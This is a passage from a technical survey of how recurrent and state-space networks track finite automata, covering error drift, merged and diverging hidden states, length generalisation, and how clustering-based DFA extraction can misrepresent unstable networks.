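$$e(t) = e(0) + \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} \eta_j.$$

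If the new errors tend to point the same way, the total grows in proportion to $t$. Let $d$ be the average drift per pass and $M$ the smallest distance between two states, both measured after the readout's weights. If the network fails when the drift reaches a share $\tau$ of $M$, it fails after about

$$T \approx \frac{\tau M}{d}$$

passes. With $M = 2$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $d = 0.01$, this gives 100, the number of zeros that brought the capped parity network to the boundary. If the errors had the same size but random signs, they would largely cancel. Their sum would grow with the square root of $t$ and would take about 10,000 passes to reach the same size.

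The number of states affects the estimate through $M$. Chung and colleagues show that if $n$ states lie within a distance $B$ of their centre in $r$ dimensions, then

$$M \le \frac{2B}{n^{1/r} - 1}.$$

Two states on a line can be $2B$ apart, as 1 and −1 are when $B = 1$. With 60 states in a plane, the spacing falls to about $0.3B$, so the same drift would cause failure much sooner unless the network used more dimensions or a larger range.

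The paper acknowledges a gap in the derivation. The theorem determines what $A_s$ does inside $U$ but does not constrain how it treats errors outside $U$, and $A_s could carry some of those errors into $U$. The drift $d$ therefore depends on something the theory does not determine, and nobody can measure it directly in a trained network. Chung and colleagues test the formula only through its observable consequences.

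### Spread within a state and separation between states

Their main measurement is a ratio, $q(t)$. They run a network on many strings, group its hidden states after $t$ symbols by the correct automaton state, and take the average of each group. Then

$$q(t) = \frac{R(t)}{M(t)},$$

where $R(t)$ is the mean distance of a hidden state from its own group's average, and $M(t)$ is the smallest distance between two groups' averages. Both are distances after the readout's weight matrix. When $q(t)$ is below 0.5, a hidden state at the mean distance is still closer to its own average than to any other, whatever direction the error takes.

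Because the averages are recalculated at each step, $R(t)$ detects only drift that differs between strings. If every hidden state for one automaton state shifted by the same amount, the average would shift too and $R(t)$ would not change. In the capped parity network, drift does differ between strings, because it depends on how many zeros the network read in each state.

### Trained networks on three groups

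The experiments use finite groups, treated as automata in which every symbol permutes the states. No symbol sends two different states to the same state, so the input never erases an earlier error. $C_2$ is parity, $C_6$ is addition modulo 6, and $S_3$ is the six ways of rearranging three objects, where the order of the inputs matters. The network must output the current state after every symbol instead of one label at the end.

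Chung and colleagues trained each network on strings of length 2, then increased the length in stages up to 60. They then tested it on 2,000 new strings at each length from 100 to 1,000, in steps of 100. The table gives the greatest length at which accuracy was at least 90%, first for one-layer networks and then for two-layer networks. A dash means the network did not complete the training stages, and 60 means it completed them but scored below 90% on every longer test.

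| Network | Recurrence | $C_2$ | $C_6$ | $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | affine | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Negative Mamba | affine | 1000 / 1000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 1000 / 1000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated network | affine | 1000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1000 |
| Tanh (Elman) network | state-dependent | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 |
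| State-gated network | state-dependent | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 |

Mamba multiplies each hidden number by a factor between 0 and 1. Negative Mamba allows factors down to −1, and Mamba-3 allows complex factors. The token-gated and state-gated networks give the most direct comparison because they differ only in their gates. The token-gated network's gate depends only on the symbol, while the state-gated network's gate also depends on the previous hidden state. The token-gated network passed $C_6$ only up to 300 or 400 symbols, while the state-gated network passed it at every length tested.

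Each figure is the best of 81 runs (27 settings with three random seeds each), which makes the less reliable networks look better than they typically are. On $S_3$, the two-layer token-gated network reached length 1,000 with its best seed, but its mean over three seeds was 467, with a standard deviation of 462. The tanh and state-gated networks reached 1,000 with every seed. No test was longer than 1,000, so it is unknown from these results whether any network is correct at every length.

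Chung and colleagues also replaced the tanh in a one-layer Elman network with other functions. On $S_3$, the network still reached 1,000 with ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), with a coordinate-wise maximum or minimum, and with a function that sorts pairs of units. Saturation at both ends, as in tanh, is therefore not the only way to correct errors. Two functions that rescale the whole hidden vector, layer normalisation and projection onto a sphere, did not complete training. Chung and colleagues offer the intuition that rescaling treats nearly all directions in $U$ alike and so cannot shrink errors around each state separately. They tested most of the variants in only one setting, with three seeds.

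The experiments cover only finite groups. The same split between affine and state-dependent networks appeared in two further groups, but tasks closer to language, such as bracket matching or code execution, remain for later work.

### What happens to an injected error

To test error correction directly, Chung and colleagues ran each one-layer $S_3$ network twice on the same 200 strings. In one run, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the hidden state after 20 symbols. By symbol 1,000, the distance between the runs had shrunk to a median of about 0.000005 times its initial size in the tanh network and 0.00004 times in the state-gated network.

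None of the affine networks corrected the error. In Mamba, 26% of it remained at symbol 60, and in Negative Mamba, 47% remained at symbol 100. In Gated DeltaProduct, the error fell only to 44%. In the token-gated network, it grew by a factor of about $4 \times 10^{11}$ by symbol 500, the furthest that network could track $S_3$.

A network can keep working as its errors grow because the distances between its states grow too. An affine network applies the same matrices in any two runs on the same string, so how the gap between the runs grows or shrinks doesn't depend on which state either run is in. Mamba's factors below 1 shrink both errors and useful differences, while the token-gated network's matrix enlarges both. Predicting when a network will fail therefore requires comparing the size of its errors with the distances between its states.

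Shrinking everything can be harmless in a language model because much old information no longer matters. *STEPQuant* (2026) measured the effect of a single rounding error in the recurrent state of Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with layers related to DeltaNet. The effect on the readout averaged 50% of its initial size over steps 2 to 16 and 4% over steps 129 to 1,024. A network that has to remember a parity bit for 1,000 steps must forget more slowly than that.

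### The ratio at the point of failure

On $S_3$, $q(t)$ stayed below 0.5 in the tanh and state-gated networks. In one-layer Mamba and Mamba-3, which had not learned the task, it was above 0.5 from the first steps. In Negative Mamba, Gated DeltaProduct and the token-gated network, it started below 0.5 and rose above 0.5 before accuracy fell below 90%, as the accumulation formula predicts.

The direction of the spread also changed in Negative Mamba and the token-gated network. At first, most of it lay outside $U$, where it does little harm, but the spread inside $U$ overtook it near the length at which each network failed. In Gated DeltaProduct, more of the spread was inside $U$ from the start, but it was small relative to the separation between states. Chung and colleagues suggest that this is why the network failed at a longer length than most affine networks, even though it did not correct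 errors.

Across 107 affine runs, the step at which $q(t)$ exceeded 0.5 had a correlation of 0.87 with the greatest length the network passed, both on logarithmic scales. Thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 gave correlations between 0.88 and 0.90, so the result does not depend on the choice of 0.5. At the greatest length passed, the median of $q(t)$ was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.08), so the networks tended to fail when the spread within a state had become about as large as the smallest separation between states. They failed after $q(t)$ exceeded 0.5 partly because that threshold is set for the worst case, in which an error points straight at the nearest other state.

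The correlation is good evidence that these networks fail because the spread grows, rather than because of a sudden fault. It is weaker evidence for the formula $T \approx \tau M / d$, because the crossing step comes from measuring $q(t)$ on long strings, not from an independent estimate of the drift. Some correlation is also expected, since $q(t)$ and the accuracy depend on the same hidden states and readout.

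### Why parity is a weak test

Several affine networks reached 1,000 on parity, and the theorem allows this. An affine network can represent parity exactly if the symbol 1 applies the map

$$h \to -h + (c_E + c_O),$$

which swaps the vectors for the even and odd states. An error $\delta$ becomes $-\delta$ after one 1 and $\delta$ again after two. It never shrinks, but it does no harm as long as it is smaller than half the distance between the two vectors.

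Parity leaves more room for such errors than larger counters do. If $k$ states are evenly spaced on a circle of radius $r$, the distance between neighbours is $2r\sin(\pi/k)$, which is $2r$ for parity and $r$ for counting modulo 6 ($C_6$). The angle can be wrong by up to 90° for parity but only 30° for $C_6$. A network that multiplies by real numbers also avoids errors of angle, so a multiplier of −0.99 still gives the right sign.

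A pass mark of 90% on random strings weakens the test further. The capped parity network would pass easily at length 1,000, because it gets so few random strings wrong. Passing at length 1,000 on parity therefore does not show that a network corrects errors, or even that it is right on every string of length 102.

### Expressive power and error control

Earlier theory mostly concerned which automata an affine recurrence could represent with the best possible weights. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proved that a network whose eigenvalues are all non-negative real numbers cannot track parity in finite precision, even if its matrices are not diagonal. Unless $m$ is a power of two, counting modulo $m$ requires non-real eigenvalues, which correspond to rotations.

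Grazzi and colleagues also proved that some affine networks can represent every regular language. These networks multiply the hidden state by products of generalised Householder matrices, each of which changes a vector along only one direction. With the right strength, such a matrix is a reflection, which can swap two states. A network may need up to $2^n$ layers to represent an automaton with $n$ states.

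DeltaNet uses one such matrix per symbol. Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) used several in *DeltaProduct*, and found that a single layer needs two matrices per symbol to track $S_3$ reliably beyond the training length. They also proved that two layers of DeltaNet are enough for $S_3$, but the two-layer networks they trained did poorly, and DeltaNet needed three layers in practice.

Networks with diagonal matrices show the same gap. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, proved that one layer with complex diagonal matrices can track a group at finite precision exactly when the order of its inputs doesn't matter. Two layers can track $S_3$. The first records whether the number of swaps is even or odd, and the second rotates among three positions in a direction that depends on the first. Yet none of the diagonal networks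 that Shakerinava and colleagues trained on $S_3$ passed at length 100 or beyond, under a test that Chung and colleagues later adopted.

Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation. When they started training close to the hand-built solution, the network learned the task and stayed accurate on strings at least four times as long as those in training. This is compatible with the drift account. A usable solution exists but training seldom finds it, and the drift in the solutions it does find determines how long strings can get before the network fails.

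One of their lemmas also suggests the same conclusion as the affine theorem. Suppose that a one-layer diagonal network tracks a group, and that some input makes one of its hidden coordinates shrink, grow or move steadily in one direction. By the lemma, another network can track the same group with that coordinate held constant. The coordinates that matter must therefore rotate without changing size. This rotation lets the network hold the state indefinitely, but it also preserves the size of any error, so the network cannot correct errors.

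State dependence does not guarantee success either. In single-layer tests by Shakerinava and colleagues, an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network reached length 1,000 on six groups but did not extrapolate on the other three. One of those three was addition modulo 60, on which a diagonal network called AUSSM reached 240. Results for the same network can also differ between studies. One-layer AUSSM reached 940 on $C_6$ in the tests by Shakerinava and colleagues but only 200 in tests by Chung and colleagues, although both teams used the same training and test lengths and reported the best of three seeds.

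Other recent results mostly agree with the split between affine and state-dependent networks. Mishra and colleagues trained networks on $S_3$ at length 128. Gated DeltaProduct was nearly perfect up to length 256 and then failed, while a GRU and their own nonlinear network stayed at or above 99.5% accuracy up to 512. On $S_5$, the rearrangements of five objects, *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports low accuracy at length 512 for every network it compares, all trained at length 128. But *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) describes a linear network that matched an LSTM on all the permutation tasks from $S_2$ to $S_5$. This shows that an affine network can learn these tasks, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem is about whether a network can correct errors, not whether it can fit the data.

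### Removing the added vector

Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, traced much of the drift in one kind of affine network to a vector that the network adds to the hidden state at each step. Before adding it, the network multiplies the hidden state by a product of exact reflections. Both the reflections and the vector depend on the input symbol, but the reflections alone can represent every task in the study. Howe trained networks with and without the added vector on strings of length 32, using five seeds, and tested them up to length 512.

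| Task | Median accuracy at symbol 512, with added vector | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Counting modulo 3 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| $S_4$ | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| $S_5$ | 0.20 | 1.00 |

All of these networks were accurate at the training length. For parity, $S_4$, $S_5$ and a fourth group, $A_5$, Howe also set the added vector to zero in networks trained with it, without retraining them. This restored accuracy at length 512 in 18 of 20 runs when the network had the smallest sufficient number of reflections. So the reflections had usually learned the automaton, and the added vector was causing the errors on longer strings. With more reflections than necessary, zeroing the vector worked in only one or two of five parity runs.

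These results are consistent with the affine theorem. Without the added vector, the network is still affine and still cannot correct errors, but its errors are much smaller. In the formula, $d$ falls and $T$ rises, perhaps far beyond the 512 symbols in the test. The experiment also shows that the drift was not inevitable. Howe also started some networks from an exact solution with the added vector at zero. Training made the vector grow, and accuracy at symbol 512 fell to 0.50 on parity and 0.23 on $S_5$.

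The finding may not carry over to other affine networks. Howe notes that PD-SSM, introduced in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025), stays exact on long $S_5$ strings despite its added vector. But in the tests by Chung and colleagues, PD-SSM reached only 100 on $S_3$ with one layer and 60 with two, so its success also seems to depend on how researchers train and test it.

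Counting modulo 3 produced drift even without the added vector, and Howe leaves open why it differs from the other tasks. A network can solve this task by rotating its hidden state by 120° for each symbol counted, which leaves a margin of 60° on either side. If the learned angle is off by 0.1°, the accumulated error reaches 60° after 600 counted symbols, because an affine update does not correct it.

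## Merging and divergence: states that run together or spread apart

Besides drifting, a network's hidden states can merge or diverge. They merge when hidden states for different automaton states move together until they become indistinguishable, and they diverge when hidden states for the same automaton state move apart or grow without limit.

### One parity rule with two multipliers

A parity network whose state is a single number $h$ can show both faults. It starts at $h = 1$. Every symbol multiplies $h$ by a constant $c$, and the symbol 1 also flips its sign. After $t$ symbols, $h$ is $c^t$ if the number of 1s is even and $-c^t$ if it is odd, so the distance between the two states is $2c^t$.

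| Symbols read | $h$ with $c = 0.95$ | $h$ with $c = 1.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | ±0.21 | ±4.3 |
| 60 | ±0.046 | ±18.7 |
| 90 | ±0.0099 | ±80.7 |

Suppose training has put the readout's threshold at 0.01 instead of 0. With $c = 0.95$, an even string leaves $h$ at 0.0104 after 89 symbols and at 0.0099 after 90. The network therefore rejects every string of 90 symbols or more. The language it accepts is finite, and the minimal DFA has 179 states, because the machine must count symbols as well as track parity until it can no longer accept.

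At length 90, moving the threshold back to 0 would still repair the network, but noise or rounding can make this repair impossible. If noise moves $h$ by up to 0.001 at each step, its total effect can reach almost 0.02, and after 77 symbols an even string and an odd string can end at the same value of $h$. Some processors round single-precision numbers below about $10^{-38}$ to zero. On these, $h$ becomes zero after 1,703 symbols, and from then on no readout can recover parity from the hidden state.

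With $c = 1.05$, the misplaced threshold does no harm because $h$ is never between 0 and 0.01. The noise does no harm either. Its total effect grows along with $h$ but is always less than 2% of what $h$ would be without noise. The half-lines above 1 and below −1 also satisfy Casey's conditions on regions, with noise of up to 0.05 per step.

But $h$ never returns to an earlier size. After about 1,819 symbols it exceeds the largest single-precision number and becomes infinite. In standard computer arithmetic, infinity keeps its sign, so this network still gives the right answers. A network that subtracted one infinite number from another would get an undefined result.

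Growth can make clustering fail long before that. Suppose someone runs the network on many random strings of 60 symbols, records $h$ after every symbol, and applies k-means with three centres. The tightest grouping has one region of large positive values, one of large negative values, and a middle region from about −5.5 to 5.5. The middle region contains nearly every hidden state from the first 35 symbols, whether the string so far is even or odd, so it cannot represent either state of the parity machine. With two centres, k-means can separate the values by sign and recover the right machine, but a researcher who doesn't know the language has no reason to choose two. On strings longer than 60 symbols, every new hidden state lies outside the recorded range.

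Among the trained networks that Chung and colleagues tested, the Mamba variants behave like the multiplier 0.95 and the token-gated network like 1.05.

### When every update contracts

Contraction kept the tanh parity network correct because it acted within each region separately. Multiplying by 0.95 pulls all hidden states together, including those that need to stay apart.

The same happens in any network whose updates multiply the distance between every pair of hidden states by at most a factor $c < 1$. If two copies of the network start a distance $D$ apart and read the same $r$ symbols, they end at most $c^rD$ apart. If the readout requires a minimum distance between accepting and rejecting states, symbols from far enough back cannot affect the label. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (Hammer and Tiño, 2003) connects such networks with automata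 that remember only a fixed number of recent symbols. These automata recognise the same class of languages that networks can recognise under Gaussian noise.

Contraction can be an advantage when only recent symbols matter. Hammer and Tiño proved that networks with a fixed contraction factor are learnable in a standard statistical sense, whatever the distribution of the training examples, which is not true of recurrent networks in general. Parity, however, depends on the first symbol as much as the last.

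### Merged states in trained networks

A network can also merge some automaton states and keep the others apart. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, looked for this in networks trained on about 500 random regular languages, with minimal DFAs of up to 14 states. They trained each network on 1,000 strings, half of them in the language and half made by swapping or shuffling the symbols of strings in the language, so that some wrong strings closely resembled right ones. They then trained decoders, classifiers that predict the current DFA state from the network's hidden state.

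The decoders were not very accurate, and their accuracy fell as the number of DFA states grew. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. Even an oversized nonlinear decoder never fitted its training data perfectly, so the low accuracy was probably not due to the choice of a simple decoder.

Michalenko and colleagues then combined DFA states into groups, at each step joining the two states or groups whose union gave the highest decoding accuracy. Fewer groups are easier to decode in any case, so they compared the result with joining states at random. The chosen groups gave higher accuracy than the random ones, and a few unions were usually enough to reach 90% accuracy. In a language of simple email addresses, the first unions joined states that read a run of letters at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the unions tended to join states at the same position in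 the string.

In these results, the decoders could not fully separate the hidden states for different DFA states, but this does not show that those hidden states are identical. If the network reached exactly the same hidden state for two states of the minimal DFA, it would mislabel some string. The email network of Weiss and colleagues made an error of this kind when it accepted 25.net, as if it had already read an @ sign, although other faults could produce the same error.

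Merging is harmless and even necessary when no continuation separates two prefixes. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a network with 100 ReLU units on every parity string of up to 10 symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a tree, with a separate state for every training string. Then states merged until the automaton was finite, and the network became correct on strings far longer than those in training. In tests of this task, the error stayed near zero up to length 10,000. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on all future outputs.

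According to their theory, two hidden states can merge during training only if the correct labels agree after every continuation in the training data. If the data lack the continuation that separates two states, training could merge states that must stay distinct to recognize the language. In Tomita 4, for example, only strings that begin with 000 separate the prefix 0 from the empty prefix, so without those strings no training label would distinguish the two. Van Rossem and Saxe avoided this problem by training on all short strings, whereas Michalenko and colleagues used a sample of 1,000.

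### Collapse just beyond the training length

Some networks fit a regular language perfectly at the lengths they were trained on but fail almost at once on longer strings. Terzić, Hersche and colleagues (2024), in *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models*, found this in state-space models with complex diagonal matrices that are selective, meaning they depend on the input symbol.

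One of their tasks was Even Pairs, the language of binary strings whose first and last symbols are the same. The network needs to remember the first symbol and compare it with the latest one. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the diagonal model was perfect up to that length. Over all lengths from 1 to 500, its best run out of three averaged 54.5% accuracy. A network that was perfect up to length 40 and guessed on longer strings would average 54%, so the model was barely better than guessing beyond its training range. Mamba scored 100% on the same test, so not all selective models fail this way.

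A harder task used $D_{30}$, the 60 symmetries of a regular polygon with 30 sides, where the order of the inputs matters. Terzić and colleagues trained on lengths up to 90 and tested up to 600. The best one-layer run averaged 61.0%, and the mean of three runs was 28.6%. Adding layers made the best result worse:

| Layers | Best average accuracy on $D_{30}$, lengths up to 600 | Mean of three runs |
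|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 28.4% |
| 3 | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 23.9% |

At every depth, the model could reach 100% at the training lengths. More capacity therefore did not help it find a solution that lasts.

As in Howe's experiments, the added vector in the update affected the results. On a 60-state task in which order does not matter, a diagonal model with a linear readout averaged 100% without the vector and 65.8% with it. The vector hurt performance on long strings in that task, but on $D_{30}$, where order matters, the model could not learn without it. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, so only the added vector can make the hidden state depend on input order.

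Terzić and colleagues measured accuracy, not hidden states, so their results don't show whether the states drifted, merged or diverged. Merging is possible in Even Pairs. All the factors in the diagonal model have the same size, $\beta$, which the researchers set before training to at most 1. If $\beta$ is below 1, the trace of the first symbol fades as $h$ does when $c = 0.95$.

Their own model, SD-SSM, also has an affine update, but its best runs averaged at least 99.9% on every task. It uses full matrices instead of diagonal ones, and it rescales the hidden state before a linear readout. Rescaling can undo shrinkage that affects all states equally. In the parity example, dividing $h$ by its size turns $\pm 0.95^t$ back into ±1, until rounding or noise has destroyed the sign. The readout can matter as much as the update, since replacing the linear readout with a two-layer one lowered the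 best average on modular arithmetic from 99.9% to 71.9%.

### Hidden states that training never reached

Growth can cause errors even when the hidden state still contains the right information. Suppose the parity network with $c = 1.05$ accepts only when $h$ is between 0 and 20. This readout is right on every string of up to 61 symbols, because $h$ is at most 19.6 by then. At 62 symbols, an even string leaves $h$ at 20.6 and the network rejects it. Training on strings of up to 60 symbols can't separate this readout from the correct one, because both classify all of those strings correctly.

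*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) proposes this type of explanation for modern recurrent language models. Its "unexplored states hypothesis" is that a model fails on long inputs because it reaches hidden states unlike any that occurred in training. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters and a training length of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), the standard deviation of the hidden state nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192.

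They tested the hypothesis by changing the hidden state from which training examples start. Normally this is zero. They continued training existing Mamba-2 models for 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with one of several other starting states:

- Random noise with a fixed variance slightly improved a model with 370 million parameters and did not help the larger ones.
- Noise with the mean and variance of the model's own final states helped models with 370 and 780 million parameters, but not one with 1.3 billion.
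- The final state from a different text enabled all the models to handle inputs of 32,000 tokens.

The last method worked about as well as carrying over the hidden state from an earlier part of the same long text. This supports the hypothesis, because the models needed practice with realistic hidden states more than they needed long training texts. With 500 steps, the method extended the working length from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

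The repaired models also show that large hidden states are not the problem in themselves. Their states were larger than the original model's at almost every position, but the spread changed little past the training length. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu worked mainly with text, where a model can do well without an exact finite set of states. Steady statistics would not be enough for parity, since a network could keep the same spread while failing to separate even from odd.

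*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains a similar failure differently. A Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters was given a text made only of line breaks. Beyond the training length of about 8,000 tokens, the mean and variance of some parts of its hidden state rose sharply. In one part examined, a few outlying numbers accounted for most of the increase. A multiplier like 1.05 cannot be the cause, because Mamba-2's multipliers are always below 1. But the model also adds to its hidden state at every token, and some parts discarded almost nothing. In three of the eight parts shown for one layer, more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution remained after 8,000 tokens.

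If the model adds the same amount to such a memory at each step and retains 99.7% of each addition after 8,000 steps, the total levels off only at about 2.7 million times that amount, so it keeps growing over any ordinary text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reduced the failure without retraining by multiplying the retention factor by 0.9999 at each step and scaling down the additions. The extra factor alone would limit the total to about 10,000 times a single addition. The steady growth doesn't explain why the rise is so sharp, which may also involve changes in what the lower layers pass up.

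They conclude that the model has not learned to forget, because its hidden state is so large that it could store everything in a training text. The two explanations are partly compatible. Forced forgetting keeps the hidden state closer to the range seen in training, so its success also fits Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's hypothesis. But the repaired models have larger hidden states, which is evidence against the idea that accumulation always causes failure.

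### Divergence inside a bounded space

Hidden states can diverge even when they are bounded. A tanh network keeps every unit between −1 and 1, but its update may stretch small distances between states and fold the result back into the same space. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) gives an example with three tanh units and fixed weights. The network receives no varying input, so it behaves like one that reads the same symbol repeatedly. It outputs A if the first unit is below 0 and B otherwise.

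Kolen started the network from 1,000 hidden states within a ball of radius 0.01 and followed them all:

| Step | The 1,000 hidden states | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | within a ball of radius 0.01 | A |
| 1 | stretched in one direction | B |
| 7 | on both sides of the output boundary for the first time | A and B |
| 10 | no longer recognisable as a ball, but back on one side | A |
| 17 | spreading along a two-dimensional sheet | A and B |
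| 50 | across the whole attractor | A and B |

The greatest distance between any two of the 1,000 hidden states grew exponentially until the states had spread across the attractor, the set in which hidden states remain in the long run. In dynamical systems theory, this is known as sensitivity to initial conditions, one of the marks of chaos. For the first six steps, all 1,000 states gave the same outputs, so a test with short continuations would treat them as one automaton state.

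State-dependent updates can correct errors, but they can also amplify them while the hidden states stay bounded. In an affine network, by contrast, if an error grows exponentially under a repeated symbol, the hidden states must eventually grow without limit.

Greater precision helps less when errors double at every step than when the state drifts steadily. Under steady drift, halving the error per step doubles the time the state takes to reach the boundary. When errors double, halving the initial error gains only one step. An initial error of 0.001 takes 10 steps to grow to about 1, and an initial error of 0.000001 takes 20.

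### Why some region always has several successors

The doubling map, which Kolen also uses as an example, shows why smaller regions don't solve the problem. It takes a number $x$ from 0 up to but not including 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part. The output is A if $x$ is below 1/2 and B otherwise, so the successive outputs are the binary digits of $x$, with A for 0 and B for 1. Any two different numbers differ in some digit, so they eventually give different outputs, however close they are.

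If the numbers are divided into finitely many regions, each with a single output, some region must contain two different numbers, because there are infinitely many numbers. The outputs of these two numbers eventually differ, so the map must at some step send them from a shared region into different ones. That shared region therefore has at least two successors. Similarly, in Kolen's network, any region that contains a small ball of points on the attractor eventually splits across several others, even though every point receives the same input.

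Such a split appears in the extracted automaton as a nondeterministic transition, in which one state and one symbol lead to several next states. The network itself is deterministic, but the transition looks nondeterministic because the region groups together hidden states whose differences affect later outputs. Kolen notes that it is very hard to tell a nondeterministic machine with few states from a deterministic one with many.

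Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, proved a result about finite partitions of a network's hidden states in which no region contains both accepting and rejecting states. If every region has exactly one successor for each symbol, the regions form a DFA that matches the network on every string. So if the network's language is not regular, every such partition has a region with several successors for the same symbol. The result does not depend on chaos, and the uncapped parity network, which counts its opening zeros, is a non-chaotic example.

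Blair and Pollack used this result to look for non-regular languages in networks with two hidden units, trained on Tomita's small published sets of example strings. They started with one accepting and one rejecting region, and split each region whenever its points had different successors. A computer can do this only on a finite grid, so they compared two grids. For the network trained on Tomita 2, the number of states rose from 341 on a 200 by 200 grid to 881 on a 500 by 500 grid. This increase is strong evidence, though not proof, that the network's language was not regular. Further training did not change the result.

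A very small difference in weights can separate the two kinds of network. The network trained on Tomita 4 had learned all its training strings by pass 371 through the data, but extraction with the finer grid still produced machines with up to 2,564 states. The next pass moved the weights by a total distance of 0.004, and the same procedure then stopped after three steps with the correct four-state DFA.

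## What clustering extractors return from an unstable network

Blair and Pollack kept splitting regions until no conflicts remained, so a rising number of states was a sign of trouble. Most clustering extractors give no such sign, because they fix the regions in advance and settle conflicts by a rule. They return a tidy DFA whether or not the network behaves like one. The DFA may be more accurate than the network or much less accurate, and its size and appearance seldom show which.

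### Collecting and partitioning the hidden states

The extractor first collects a set of hidden states. Marzouk describes two ways to do this, running the network on sampled strings or using breadth-first search, which tries every symbol from the initial hidden state and then from each state it reaches. Either way, the strings have a maximum length. If drift takes 102 symbols to cause an error, strings of 60 symbols will not show it. If hidden states diverge, longer strings produce states outside the recorded range.

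The extractor then divides the hidden states into regions. The oldest method is a grid, which cuts the range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals, giving $q^N$ regions for $N$ units. With two intervals per unit, 8 units give 256 regions and 50 units give about $10^{15}$. K-means avoids this growth because the researcher chooses the number of regions, $K$. But extraction cannot succeed if $K$ is smaller than the number of states in the minimal DFA. Weiss and colleagues point out that neither method can detect during extraction that its partition is too coarse. Researchers therefore usually run the extractor with several settings and choose the best DFA by some heuristic.

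### How a conflict arises and disappears

In the capped parity network, each 0 adds 0.01 to $h$. Suppose an extractor divides the hidden states into an upper region, where $h > 0$, and a lower region, where $h \le 0$. When the network reads a 1 followed by 200 zeros, the zeros move $h$ from −1 to 1, and the network reads a 0 at 101 different values of $h$ in the lower region. From 100 of these values, $h$ stays in the lower region, but from $h = 0$ it moves to the upper one. The lower region therefore has two successors for the symbol 0, although each hidden state has only one.

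A DFA allows only one successor for each state and symbol, so the extractor has to choose. A majority vote chooses the lower region by 100 to 1. Once other strings have supplied the transitions on the symbol 1, the result is the minimal DFA for parity. The network wrongly accepts a 1 followed by 101 zeros, but the DFA rejects it because the vote discarded the one transition that caused the error.

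Smaller regions do not help until they are very small. Suppose that the hidden states are spread evenly over a region of width $w$ and that a symbol moves each of them by $d$ in the same direction. Only those within $d$ of the boundary leave, which is a share of $d/w$. The majority stays whenever

$$w > 2d,$$

and the drift then leaves no trace in the automaton. In the parity network $d$ is 0.01, so with 20 regions of width 0.1, nine out of ten values in a region stay there on a 0, and the extractor still returns the two-state DFA. If each of the 201 values has its own region, the conflicts disappear and the extractor returns the network's true 201-state machine. A grid with 200 intervals per unit is feasible for one unit, but for eight units it would have about $2.6 \times 10^{18}$ regions.

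Breadth-first search never records conflicting transitions for a region. Marzouk explains that it stops following a path when it reaches a region it has already visited, so each region's transitions come from the first hidden state found there. Even if each region of the capped parity network holds just two values, the search examines only $h = 1$ and $h = -1$. Reading a 0 at $-1$ gives $-0.99$, which is in the same region, so the search ends after four transitions with the two-state DFA.

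### Merging and divergence under a majority vote

Suppose a researcher applies k-means with three centres to each of two parity networks from the previous section, and uses a majority vote for both the transitions and the accepting labels. Every symbol multiplies $h$ by 0.95 in one network and by 1.05 in the other, and the symbol 1 also flips the sign of $h$. The vote has opposite effects on the two networks.

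The network with 0.95 and a misplaced threshold of 0.01 rejects every string of 90 symbols or more. On random strings of 100 symbols, k-means puts the boundaries near −0.28 and 0.28. The two outer regions hold the hidden states from the first 24 symbols, and the middle region holds all later ones. Of the 24 steps that start from those outer states, only the last leads into the middle region, so the vote discards that transition. The extracted automaton is therefore the correct DFA for parity, in which 0 keeps the state in its outer region, 1 switches it to the other outer region, and no transition leads to the middle. It accepts half of all strings of 90 symbols, while the network accepts none.

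The network with 1.05 labels every string correctly, but on random strings of 60 symbols, the large middle region contains the start state and hidden states from both even and odd strings. Most hidden states in this region stay there on either symbol, so the vote gives the region a loop on both symbols and the automaton never leaves it. About half of the region's hidden states are accepting, so its label depends on chance variation in the sample. The extractor therefore returns a one-state automaton that accepts either every string or none.

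The same procedure returns the right automaton for a faulty network but a useless one for a correct network. K-means groups hidden states by distance, and in the correct network that distance depends more on string length than on parity.

### What minimization can repair

The last step, minimization, merges automaton states that accept the same continuations, so it can remove the extra states that harmless spread creates. Suppose breadth-first search explores the network with 1.05 on a grid with regions narrower than 0.05. Every symbol leads to a new region until $h$ overflows after about 1,819 symbols, by which point the automaton has more than 3,600 states. Minimization reduces them to two, because only the sign of $h$ affects the labels. But if the researcher stops the search early, the newest states have no outgoing transitions, so there is no complete DFA to minimize.

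Minimization cannot shrink the capped network's 201-state machine, because no two of its states are equivalent. It also cannot correct a bad partition, because, as Weiss and colleagues note, false transitions can make equivalent states appear different, and minimization does not remove these unnecessary states.

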